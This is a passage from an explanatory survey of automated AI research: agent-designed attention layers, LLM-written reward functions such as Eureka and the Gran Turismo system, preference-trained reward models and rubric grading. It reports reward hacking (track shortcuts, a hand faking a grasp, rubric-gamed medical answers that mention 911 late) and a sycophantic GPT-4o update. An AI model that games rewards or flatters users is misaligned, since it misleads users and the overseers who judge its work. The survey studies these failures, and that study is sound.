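Here *w* ⊙ *v* is the new value after a gate has set how much of it to write, *S̄* is the matrix after some fading, and *δ* is the error of the joint prediction. The address *a* is the key measured from a learned starting point, and *e* is the same address after the erase gate, whose average setting is *β*. The learned number *c* sets the vector's influence, and *κ* keeps the corrections the right size when the starting point moves.

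If the value is 10 and the two memories together predict 6, the error is 4. When *c*²*β*/*κ* is 0.1, correcting the vector reduces the error from 4 to 3.6, and the matrix learns from the remaining 3.6. The limits on *c* and *κ* keep *c*²*β*/*κ* below a sixth, and it is under 1% when training starts. Each correction to the vector is small, but the vector never fades, so it can accumulate what many tokens have in common.

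Four agents contributed to the design. One with a background in linear attention added the vector, drawing on an earlier human design, and another made the starting point adjustable. An agent trained on adaptive filtering supplied *κ*. The next version corrected the matrix first, which improved the loss but weakened reasoning and retrieval. In round 68, an agent with a background in predictive representations concluded that the order was wrong and reversed it. ("Trained" here means only that the agent had read a text on the subject.)

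### How the retrieval gain shrank

In the retrieval tests, the model must find a fact, such as a number, hidden in a long irrelevant text. In the full test, the model had to write the answer itself. Generating answers takes time, so the search used a proxy that gave the model the first token of the correct answer and checked whether it would predict each remaining token correctly, given the correct tokens before it.

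| Retrieval accuracy, per cent | GDN2 | CFDN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search proxy, 150 million weights | 28.9 | 50.0 | 21.1 |
| Full test, 150 million weights | 25.8 | 29.8 | 4.0 |
| Full test, 1.3 billion weights | 66.9 | 67.3 | 0.4 |

The longer texts in the full test explain little of the drop, since the gain at 150 million weights was still only 5 points on the same tasks and text lengths as the proxy. The worst mismatch came in the simplest task with texts of 4,000 tokens, where CFDN could evidently continue an answer that had been started for it but could hardly ever begin one. It scored 98% on the proxy and 1% when it had to write the answer, while GDN2 scored 25% and 19%.

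Retrieval dominated the search. The scores Liu and colleagues published for CFDN, KDA and GDN are enough to work out the three scales, which imply that retrieval supplied about three quarters of CFDN's winning score. With a retrieval gain of 5 points instead of 21, the score would have been about 0.45. The reasons CFDN did well on the proxy mostly did not carry over to the real task, though nothing suggests that the agents set out to exploit the proxy.

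CFDN still has the advantage in the larger models. Liu and colleagues gave each design the same amount of computation, so those that needed more computation per word trained on less text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 16 is equivalent to choosing at random among 16 equally likely words. The other rows give accuracy in per cent.

| 1.3 billion weights | GDN | KDA | GDN2 | CFDN |
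|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, billions | 100.0 | 99.2 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 16.27 | 16.05 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on last words of passages | 12.04 | 11.66 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 53.73 | 53.90 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Hidden facts | 54.99 | 59.11 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Facts from real documents | 33.17 | 32.47 | 32.52 | 33.41 |

CFDN is ahead in every row, despite using less training text than GDN or KDA, and the result is better controlled than ASI-ARCH's. However, several of the margins are very small, and each design was trained only once, with random seed 3407. On real documents, a task the search never used, CFDN beat the oldest design by 0.24 points. On common-sense questions it led GDN2 by 1.9 points, but 0.8 of those came from BoolQ, which also distorted the ASI-ARCH comparison.

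### What the team's organisation contributed

Liu and colleagues repeated the search with one feature removed at a time. The best score fell from 1.04 to 0.76 when the agents took turns in a fixed order, to 0.56 when they lost their private notes between rounds, and to 0.54 without the texts on different fields. The team without those texts found its best design in round 22 and made no further progress, which fits the hypothesis that similar agents run out of ideas sooner.

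Each team ran only one search, and one exceptional design decides each score. The full team was less successful at improving earlier designs. Its new versions beat the old ones in 9 of 41 cases, compared with 15 of 46 for the team with fixed turns and 12 of 42 for the team without the different backgrounds. The scores also include the retrieval proxy, and with the lower retrieval gain, CFDN would have scored below the best designs of all three weaker teams, although their scores might have shrunk too. Repeating each search several times and ranking the winners by the full test would give a much clearer answer.

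A further search rewarded only the loss, as autoresearch does. The winning design was much better at predicting the last words of passages, with a perplexity of 46.4 against 52.3 for CFDN and 54.7 for GDN2. But it scored 42.3% on common-sense questions, below CFDN (43.3%) and GDN2 (43.6%). Liu and colleagues explain that the loss averages over many tokens, while a correct answer may depend on just a few. Liquid AI had the same problem with its first search. Surprisingly, the loss-only design beat CFDN on the simplest retrieval task with 4,000-token texts, finding the hidden fact 33% of the time against CFDN's 1%.

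### From small models to frontier models

None of these projects trained a model with more than 3 billion weights. CFDN's longest run used 87 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama-3.1-70B on 15 trillion. CFDN's advantage over GDN2 shrank with model size in Liu and colleagues' tests. At 150 million weights, CFDN's perplexity was 3.1% lower than GDN2's on Wikipedia text and 4.4% lower on last-word prediction. At 1.3 billion, it was 1.9% and 1.6% lower. Two sizes are too few to fit a trend, but the retuned comparisons of optimisers also showed gains that shrank as models grew.

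Small improvements to this family of layers are also not hard to find. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that passing the values written in one layer to the next layer modestly lowered the loss of both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. Passing on the errors had seemed the more natural idea, but it did not help. The agents' work is impressive mainly because they did so much of the research themselves, from the proposal to the analysis of a failed experiment. No one knows whether any of their layers would improve a frontier model, and finding out would take training runs that cost far more than the searches did.

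## Reward functions written by language models: Eureka and Gran Turismo

Language models that can write a new attention layer can also write a reward function, which is usually a much shorter program. In 2023 researchers at NVIDIA and three universities presented Eureka, in which a language model writes and revises rewards for simulated robots. Its rewards matched or beat those of human experts on most tasks. Sony later used a similar method to train agents in the racing game Gran Turismo, and they sometimes beat its own champion agent. Both systems relied on people to define success. Eureka measured success with formulas that people had written, and Sony's system worked reliably only when a person watched the agents and commented on their driving.

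### The reward and the measure of success

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which someone judges the result. The idea comes from biology. Animals learn from internal rewards such as the taste of food, while evolution selects them by how well they reproduce. Designing a reward then becomes a search problem:

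$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\big)$$

Here *M* is the environment, 𝒜<sub>*M*</sub>(*R*) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces in *M* when trained with reward *R*, and *F* is the fitness metric. The search has the same two nested loops as architecture search, but it is over rewards instead of architectures.

Training directly on the fitness metric often fails because success is too rare at first. In one common test, a simulated hand must turn an object to a target angle, and the metric counts consecutive successes. A hand that moves at random almost never succeeds, so it gets no information about which movements help. In the *RF-Agent* experiments, hands trained on the metric alone averaged 0.04 successes, compared with 8.56 for hands trained with a human-designed reward. Designers therefore add credit for partial progress. Automated searches for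 such rewards predate language models. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) evolved reward programs that helped agents learn better than the obvious reward for the task did.

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners about how they write rewards. Of those surveyed, 92% reported working by trial and error, and 89% thought their own rewards were less than optimal. Experiments confirmed that trial and error can overfit. A reward adjusted until one learning algorithm does well with it may work badly with another algorithm, or with different settings of the first.

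Booth and colleagues also observed experts and found that they typically judged how good each single action was in its situation. Training maximises the total reward over many actions, which can favour different behaviour. Suppose a designer gives a delivery robot 1 point for every second it spends within a metre of a door, and 20 points for going through, which ends the run. Both amounts look sensible, because going through is much better than being close. But a robot that waits beside the door for a minute collects 60 points, while one that goes straight through collects little more than 20.

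### How Eureka revises a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) automated the trial and error in *EUREKA*. Their language model, an early version of GPT-4, receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the reward can use, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. It then writes 16 reward programs independently. Some may crash, but even if each had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 1 in 65,536. In every environment the researchers tried, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

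Eureka trains a policy with each working program and scores the policy with the fitness metric. The language model then gets the code of the round's best program and a record of its training, and writes 16 new versions. Each reward is a sum of named parts, and the record lists the value of every part at several points during training. If one part hardly changed, the agent probably never learned to affect it, so the model can rescale or replace it. A search has five rounds, and Ma, Liang and colleagues ran five searches per task, training up to 400 policies for each task.

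When the model was given only the fitness scores, without the training record, its average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Revision also helped more than writing extra programs, since two rounds of 16 produced better rewards than 32 first attempts.

### A penalty that works backwards

Ma, Liang and colleagues printed one reward, for a robot hand that turns an object, to illustrate the changes the model makes. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand would have earned more by keeping its fingers away. A revision fixed this by replacing the distance with an expression that grows as the finger gets closer. The revised reward is

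$$R = 0.5\,e^{-30d} + 0.3\,e^{-10f} - 0.2\,p(\omega), \qquad p(\omega) = \begin{cases} e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)} & \text{if } \omega > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *d* measures how far the object is from its target orientation, *f* is the distance to the nearest fingertip, and *ω* is how fast the object spins. The code calls the last term an angular velocity penalty. But the exponential shrinks as the speed rises, so the penalty is largest just above the threshold of 0.5 and almost disappears at high speed.

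| Spinning speed *ω* | Points lost per step | Points lost with 1 − *e*<sup>−5(*ω*−0.5)</sup> instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.121 | 0.079 |
| 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.184 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.199 |

The term's name suggests that it was meant to discourage fast spinning, which the formula in the right-hand column would have done. With the printed version, a hand already turning the object at a speed of 0.6 can reduce its penalty by turning it faster. This may have done no harm, since the hand has to turn the object anyway. Ma, Liang and colleagues do not report how the term affected the policy. Eureka chooses rewards by the fitness of the trained policy, so it can keep a faulty term if the other terms work well enough.

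### How Eureka compares with human experts

The main test covered 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the simulator Isaac Gym, and the other 20 required two robot hands to work together. The researchers who designed the tasks had written a reward for each. Ma, Liang and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% includes ties. Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29.

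The comparison was fair in some ways. Training used the same learning algorithm for all the rewards, with settings that the benchmark's designers had tuned for the human rewards, and the final scores came from five new training runs. However, Eureka could test hundreds of rewards against the fitness metric that later decided the result, while the human experts did not get to improve their rewards with the same amount of computation.

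The average improvement also depends heavily on how one measures it. For the Isaac tasks, the usual scale is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

where "sparse" is the result of training on the fitness metric alone. A method that equals the human reward scores 1. The scale becomes unreliable when the human reward barely helps. In *RF-Agent*'s experiments, a robot arm had to open a cabinet. It succeeded 11% of the time with the human reward and 4% with the bare metric, and the standard deviations were 7 and 8 points. Eureka, now running on the newer model GPT-4o, reached 52%, for a score of 6.9. Its average over seven tasks was 2.00, apparently twice the human level, but without the cabinet it would have been 1.19.

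Results from other groups are mixed. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), Eureka succeeded 46.6% of the time on the two-handed tasks, compared with 45.9% for the human rewards. With a small model, GPT-4o-mini, Eureka averaged only 0.63 on the seven tasks in *RF-Agent*. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran Eureka ten times on each of five tasks with another small model. On all five, the average run produced a worse reward than the original, so beating the original took several runs and choosing the best. Eureka's advantage over human experts evidently depends on the language model and on how many searches are run.

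On the Isaac tasks, Eureka's rewards usually correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation was lowest on the hardest tasks. In a few cases it was negative, yet Eureka's reward still trained a much better policy than the human reward did. Starting the search from a human reward gave better results than either the human reward or Eureka alone on every task tested. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

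Eureka also helped a simulated hand learn a new skill, spinning a pen. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random positions and then to follow the sequence of positions in a spin, using the same reward throughout. A policy trained on spinning from the start could not complete a single turn. All of these results come from simulation. In 2024 some of the same researchers extended the method to real robots with DrEureka. It also used the language model to set how much physical properties such as friction varied during simulated training, so that the policy would work on a real robot. One robot dog learned to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

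### Gran Turismo, where no formula defined success

Gran Turismo 7 is a racing game with realistic physics. Sony's agent GT Sophy plays it at a superhuman level, using a reward that reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined over time. Sportsmanship, unlike finishing position, is hard to measure, and human experts usually judge it. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for rewards without a fitness metric. They gave GPT-4o a commented list of the quantities the game records and told it to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

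In each round, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions and a filter keeps five. The system trains an agent with each of the five for 300 epochs, a fifth of the full training time. GPT-4.1 then compares the agents in pairs, using game data and video from up to three minutes of driving. A standard formula turns the ten comparisons into a ranking. A researcher watches the best agent and describes what it should do differently, and GPT-4o revises the reward function accordingly. After four rounds, the system trains agents with the final reward function for the full training time.

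Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran this search ten times. They also ran it ten times with a language model writing the comments, and ten times with GPT-4o writing only one reward per round. The single-reward version works like Text2Reward, an earlier method by Tianbao Xie and colleagues in which a person comments on each new policy.

The trained agents drove 100 four-lap races, starting last against 19 of the game's own drivers. An agent counted as finishing last if it spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The last row of the table gives the average distance to the leading car for the best of the ten agents.

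| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards trained per round | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Final agents within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Final agents better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's distance to the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 metres behind the leader, and a human expert with over 25 years of experience in the series averaged 549. The agents in the table have an advantage in this comparison because each is the best of ten.

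The human comments clearly mattered. If they had made no difference, a split as uneven as 10 to 3 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Without them, the agents tended to get worse from round to round. The evidence that training five rewards per round helped is weaker. Even if it had no effect, there would be a 29% chance that the full system produced at least three of the four agents that beat GT Sophy.

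### Judging which agent drives better

To check GPT-4.1's verdicts, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues showed pairs of agents to ten people who knew the game. Two people agreed on the better agent 78.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with people 74.1% of the time when it had both the game data and the video, 71.5% with only the game data, and 63.0% with only the video. Guessing would give 50%. The people had judged from video alone, so GPT-4.1 was apparently much worse than they were at judging a race from video and used the game data to compensate.

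Human comments were still needed despite near-human agreement on pairs. One likely reason is that a comparison shows which of five agents is best, but not whether that agent drives within the rules. If all five cut corners, the winner does too, and someone still has to point this out.

The filter was meant to save training time by using earlier verdicts to reject poor rewards before training. It applies each new reward to recordings of earlier agents and checks how often the reward gives the higher score to the agent GPT-4.1 chose. The measure comes from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* and is based on Kendall's *τ*, the rank correlation used to test weight sharing. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that it needed about 100 verdicts to predict clearly better than chance. Each round added only ten, so the filter had none in the first round and 30 in the last, and it probably picked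 five rewards almost at random.

### Good ingredients, poor proportions

GPT-4o's rewards had much the same components as GT Sophy's. All 200 that the researchers examined included progress along the track, collisions and track limits, and 91% included smooth driving. Their total scores often differed from GT Sophy's, but this had little effect on where the agents finished. The correlation between a reward's similarity to GT Sophy's and its agent's finishing position was −0.18. The negative sign means that agents with more similar rewards tended to finish slightly nearer first place, but similarity explained only about 3% of the variation in finishing position.

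Much of the difference between good and bad rewards came from the weights, the numbers that set how much each ingredient counts. By changing only the weights, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues could make nearly all the generated rewards agree almost perfectly with their best one. They then retrained agents from two weak searches with the adjusted weights. One agent improved, but the other finished higher and collided more, so rewards that match very closely can still produce importantly different behaviour.

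Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in Eureka. Its performance got worse during the search on 23% of the Isaac tasks, and in three quarters of these cases the language model had changed only the numbers in the reward function. In one task it kept switching between the same few settings. In their own system, URDP, a language model chooses the components of the reward function, and Bayesian optimisation, which Auto-WEKA used to tune learning algorithms, sets their weights. URDP also skips components that repeat others. It needed about half as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best rewards. With equal numbers of runs, it succeeded on 67.5% of attempts at the two-handed tasks, compared with Eureka's 46.6%.

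### Newer methods and what they cost

*RF-Agent* keeps every reward it has tried in a tree, with each revision attached to the version it came from. It chooses which reward to revise next using an upper confidence bound, similar to the rule the CFDN team used to choose its next agent. The language model can change a reward's structure or its numbers, combine it with other successful rewards, study the revisions that led to it, or try something completely different. With GPT-4o, *RF-Agent* averaged 2.68 on the seven tasks where Eureka averaged 2.00. Without the cabinet task, the averages would be 1.34 and 1.19.

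*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores the ingredients of its rewards separately. Each has a name, a description and a record of how closely its value followed the agent's performance during training. A new reward combines up to five of them. If a round goes badly, the system returns to the previous collection, whereas Eureka continues from the best reward of the latest round even if an earlier reward was better. Liu and colleagues report that MLREF beat the strongest competing method by 25.2% on the seven Isaac tasks and by 6.6% on ten two-handed tasks.

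The first of these leads is also due to the cabinet task. Liu and colleagues took the human scores from *RF-Agent*, so the human reward for that task again counts as barely useful, and MLREF's 99.7% success rate becomes a score of 13.7.

| Average score, human reward = 1 | Eureka | *RF-Agent* | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven Isaac tasks | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| Six tasks, without the cabinet | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |

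Without the cabinet task, the oldest method leads, and MLREF's success on that one task cannot show that it is better in general. On the two-handed tasks, MLREF had the highest average, 70.8%, but the best result on only two of the ten. Eureka averaged 66.4% and *RF-Agent* 65.1%, so *RF-Agent*'s advantage over Eureka in its own experiments did not hold on these tasks. As with the methods that followed DARTS, much of the apparent progress depends on who runs the comparison and how they average the results.

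The choice of language model also made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o in MLREF, average performance on three tasks fell to 41% of its former level.

The language model's fees, however, are a negligible part of the cost, because every new reward requires a training run. The table gives the cost of one search. The Eureka figures come from *RF-Agent*'s tests, and the Gran Turismo time follows from Sony's estimate of about ten days for 1,500 epochs.

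| Search | Policies trained | Training time | Language model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, Isaac task | 80 | about the same as *RF-Agent* | $0.18–0.19 |
| *RF-Agent*, Isaac task | 80 | 9 hours on four RTX 3090 GPUs | $0.31–0.32 |
| *RF-Agent*, two-handed task | 512 | 40 hours on four RTX 3090 GPUs | not reported |
| MLREF | 81 | not reported | not reported |
| Gran Turismo, full system | 20, at a fifth of full length | about 40 days on one A100 GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4s | not reported |

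Training the final Gran Turismo agent takes another ten days. Such a search makes sense for a company that would otherwise pay experts to adjust a reward for months, but it is a slow way to try out an idea.

### Loopholes in the reward and in the metric

A reward with a loophole can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent collects points in a way the designer did not intend. The Gran Turismo study has the clearest evidence of agents benefiting from this. Some took illegal shortcuts, so Ma, Subramanian and colleagues added time off the track to their evaluation. Seven of the ten agents trained without human comments broke the limits on contact or track boundaries, although some of these violations could have come from poor driving rather than shortcuts.

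Most of the robot experiments could not detect this kind of problem, because the researchers judged policies only by the fitness metric. These human-written metrics can have loopholes too. In one two-handed task, the robot should pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the metric checks only that the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, so a policy could score 100% without pouring anything. *RF-Agent*'s policy did score 100% in tests by Liu and colleagues, who do not report whether it poured the water. A search that tries hundreds of rewards and keeps the highest scorer is prone to exploiting such loopholes.

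Even an accurate metric may leave out something that people care about. For a simulated humanoid, the metric was running speed. Ma, Liang and colleagues ran a version of Eureka in which a person described in words how the running should improve. They then showed videos to 20 people who had not taken part, and a large majority preferred the new runner to the one from the original search. The new runner was a little slower, but its gait was safer and more stable.

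Cardenoso and Caarls had a language model write the fitness metric as well as the reward. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives only a description of the robot and the goal. It writes three separate evaluation programs and chooses the best reward by a vote among them. When Cardenoso and Caarls scored the results with their own metrics, the best of ten runs was about as good as Eureka's best on most tasks and clearly better at opening the cabinet. The goals, such as running forward or keeping a pole upright, were easy to put into a formula. With a vaguer goal like sportsmanship, the model could build the same misreading of the description into both the reward and the metric, and the scores would not reveal it.

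## Reward models trained on human preferences

Writing a reward as a formula requires knowing which measurable quantities matter. People often can't say what these are for a graceful movement or a helpful answer, but they can usually tell which of two examples is better. In preference learning, people compare pairs of examples, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The model's output then serves as the reward. The method began with simulated robots and games and is now a common step in training language models.

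### Fitting a reward to choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games without showing them the true score. While an agent practised, a person compared pairs of clips of it, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, called the two equal or skipped the pair. Each response took three to five seconds on average. Throughout the process, a reward model was trained on all the choices so far, and the agent learned from the rewards it predicted.

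The reward model *r̂* gives a number to each moment of a clip, based on what the agent observes (*o<sub>t</sub>*) and does (*a<sub>t</sub>*). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the clips' totals into the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat{r}(o^i_t, a^i_t)$$

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the loss over all recorded pairs:

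$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\,\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\,\big]$$

If the person chose clip 1, *μ*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and *μ*<sub>2</sub> is 0. For a tie, both are one half. If the totals for clips 1 and 2 are 3 and 2, the predicted probability for clip 1 is *e*³/(*e*³ + *e*²) = 0.73. If the person chooses clip 1, the pair adds −ln 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss. If the person chooses clip 2, it adds −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training pushes the two totals towards the opposite order. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the totals.

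People also make mistakes. If two totals are 10 points apart, one wrong click would add about 10 to the loss and could distort the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every probability above 5% and the loss from any one pair below about 3.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. When the reward model for Pong learned only from clips made early in training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score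 any, and played extremely long rallies.

### A backflip and a false grasp

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright. A person spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints in full:

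$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,v + 0.05\,s)$$

Here *b* is the speed of backward rotation, *h* the robot's height, *v* a measure of how hard its joints are working and *s* its backward speed. The robot trained on this formula also managed a flip, but OpenAI called it "a lot less elegant". The comparison was informal, since the same team wrote the formula, gave the feedback and judged the result.

In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The reward model had predicted the evaluators' approval correctly, but the evaluators could not judge depth from the video. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped.

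### From robots to language models

A similar problem appeared when OpenAI applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose the best of several passages written by a language model. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach it a more cheerful style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Summarising news articles was harder, and after 60,000 choices the model did it by copying whole sentences 98% of the time. People still preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the articles. They had been told to penalise inaccuracy but had been told nothing about copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check.

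Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their labellers more carefully and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. For a text *x* and a summary *y*, the full reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, *π* the policy in training and *π*<sub>0</sub> the model it started from. The second term penalises summaries that the policy has become much more likely to write. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Puzzle used to measure how far a change moved a model's predictions. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only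 from examples.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests. People preferred answers from InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Past the peak

Stiennon and colleagues also weakened the penalty step by step and had people rate the results. The summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. This is called over-optimisation. Measuring it precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion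 weights. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored those policies with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With *d* as the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

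The coefficients *α* and *β* are fitted separately for each method. Larger reward models have a smaller *β*, so their scores fall less steeply. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), where its height is *α*²/(4*β*).

With the invented values *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.80 when *d* = 2, which is a divergence of 4. The divergence for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak comes at about 148 answers. With 60,000 answers, the divergence is 10, *d* is 3.16, and the gold score is 3.16 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 3.16) = 0.53. Drawing about 400 times as many answers therefore loses a third of the gain, although the small model's own score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

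For the fall to happen, the small model must be systematically wrong about unusual answers, as well as noisy. For example, it may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. The luck that inflates the winner's score in an architecture search cannot explain the fall. If a small model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking higher scorers would always help on average, though by less than the scores suggest.

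One sample question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which the small model scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model is evidently unreliable on riddles, and the experiment does not measure how far its scores differ from people's judgments.

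Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. The paper used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a policy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%. Their theory also implies that doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more divergence from the initial policy.

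### Two faults in ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said this reward had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

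With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins 175% more often than before. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, from The Decoder, reports that a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Further training then spread the habit to responses without that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

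### AI judges, rubrics and programs

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers increasingly have language models supply the judgements. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a model chose between answers according to a written list of principles. Newer methods give each question its own rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A language model acts as the grader and decides which items an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the points earned:

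$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of item *k*, and *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models checked the results. When the training grader began to accept a rubric item, the new credit counted as wrong if all three checkers rejected that item. The last two rows of the table show how much overall quality changed during training, as rated by the checkers on a seven-point scale without the rubric.

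| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong new credits, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Wrong new credits, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| Change in overall quality, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The weak grader often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part item or only mentioned the right topic. The strong grader made these mistakes about a seventh as often, but the model trained with it still got worse overall. In medicine, AI checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric points rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded being correct or leaving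 something out. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and relied on the AI checkers, though these agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

Adding up points can also favor an answer that omits the most important advice. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten pieces of general advice. An answer with all the general advice but no mention of an ambulance scores 10 out of 15, while one that only says to call an ambulance scores 5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model that, after training on medical rubrics, did not mention calling 911 until after 2,165 characters. Its answers covered more of the rubric, but by physicians' criteria not used in training, they were less appropriate than those of the same model without this training. Grouping the same rubric items so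 that an answer had to meet them together recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists other remedies, including averaging several reward models, leaving out random rubric items at each training step, and repairing the rubric before training.

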